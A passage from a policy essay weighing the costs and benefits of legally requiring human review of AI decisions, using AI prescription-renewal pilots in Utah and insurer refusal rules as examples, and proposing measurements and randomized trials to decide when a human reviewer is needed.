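The most direct objection to requiring a human decision by law is that the person may make decisions worse, as people did in some of the experiments described earlier when the AI was good. California's and Arizona's rules reduce this risk by applying only to refusals. If a doctor wrongly overturns a correct refusal, the insurer pays for unnecessary care, which is usually less harmful to the patient than going without necessary care.

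Waiting for a doctor's review can also harm patients. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and Doctronic argues in its proposal that patients miss doses while they wait for renewals. Suppose a doctor's review prevents $1.50 of harm per renewal but makes one patient in 50 miss doses, at an average harm of $100. The delay then does an average of $2 of harm per renewal, so the review leaves patients worse off even if the doctor works for free. Doctronic has a commercial interest in this argument, and its trial has not yet measured the benefit. But the company also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the medical board was comparing AI with a standard of care that many patients don't receive.

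A psychiatrist quoted in PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* doubts that the benefits will reach those who most need care, since users must already be in treatment. The psychiatrist also warns that easy renewals could keep people on drugs too long. Delay is therefore sometimes useful, and a fair comparison has to count its benefits as well as its harms.

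Mandates may also shift blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. A doctor who must sign a thousand AI decisions a day is in that position. The deployer can point to the doctor who approved the decision, which could reduce its own losses and so weaken the incentive that liability creates. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the deployer liable whether or not a person signed.

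The remaining objection is that the money spent on review could prevent more errors if spent elsewhere. At a million decisions a year, the lender's $2 checks cost $2 million and catch 3,000 of 10,000 errors. If testing and redesign halved the error rate for the same price, they would prevent 5,000 errors, and much of the improvement would last into later years. At 10,000 decisions a year, the review budget is $20,000, which is unlikely to pay for much redesign, so the objection is much stronger for large deployers than for small ones.

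Design and review also depend on each other, because developers need someone to find the errors they are supposed to design out. Legion's system must stop and call a clinician if a patient mentions suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, which may prevent more harm than having a clinician hurriedly sign every renewal. PYMNTS cites Stanford research in which a specialized AI system cut near-misses in prescriptions at a pharmacy by about a third, but only with tight limits on what it could do and human review when the drugs were dispensed. Broader models without those conditions had error rates 50% to 400% higher than existing systems. These results support spending on design, but they give no reason to remove the final human reviewer.

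### Evidence for keeping or ending a role

These objections are good reasons to make a mandate depend on results. The same measurements could justify keeping one role and ending another:

| What to measure | Reason to keep the role | Reason to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the person finds after all automated checks have run | The harm prevented, including harm to outsiders, exceeds the cost of review | The person finds almost nothing, even with enough time and good evidence |
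| Right decisions the person spoils, and delays | They do less harm than the errors would have | They do more |
| Results for similar cases with no person | Harm rises in a randomized comparison | Harm doesn't rise, and the sample is large enough to rule out a serious increase |
| Whether errors can be reversed | The harm is permanent, or victims rarely learn of it | Victims find out in time, and the deployer must put things right |

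Poor results from an understaffed role should not count against the role. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per file would find almost nothing, but that is a reason to add staff before deciding whether doctors are needed. Someone other than the deployer should measure the results, or at least be able to repeat the measurement, because the deployer may save money if the role is found unnecessary.

For very rare disasters, no feasible experiment will settle whether a human reviewer is needed, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to put that burden on those who would remove the reviewer when the harm could be large and irreversible, and on those who would require one when errors are small and easy to undo.

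Prescription renewals are common enough to test the effect of prior review. Utah could randomly assign eligible renewals to a doctor's review before or after the pharmacy receives them, and have independent researchers compare hospital visits, missed doses and unnecessary treatment. If one renewal in a thousand led to serious harm without prior review, and a doctor's review would halve that rate, researchers would need nearly 50,000 renewals in each group to detect the difference reliably. The Doctronic agreement allows the company to switch from reviewing every renewal to reviewing a sample after 1,250 patients.
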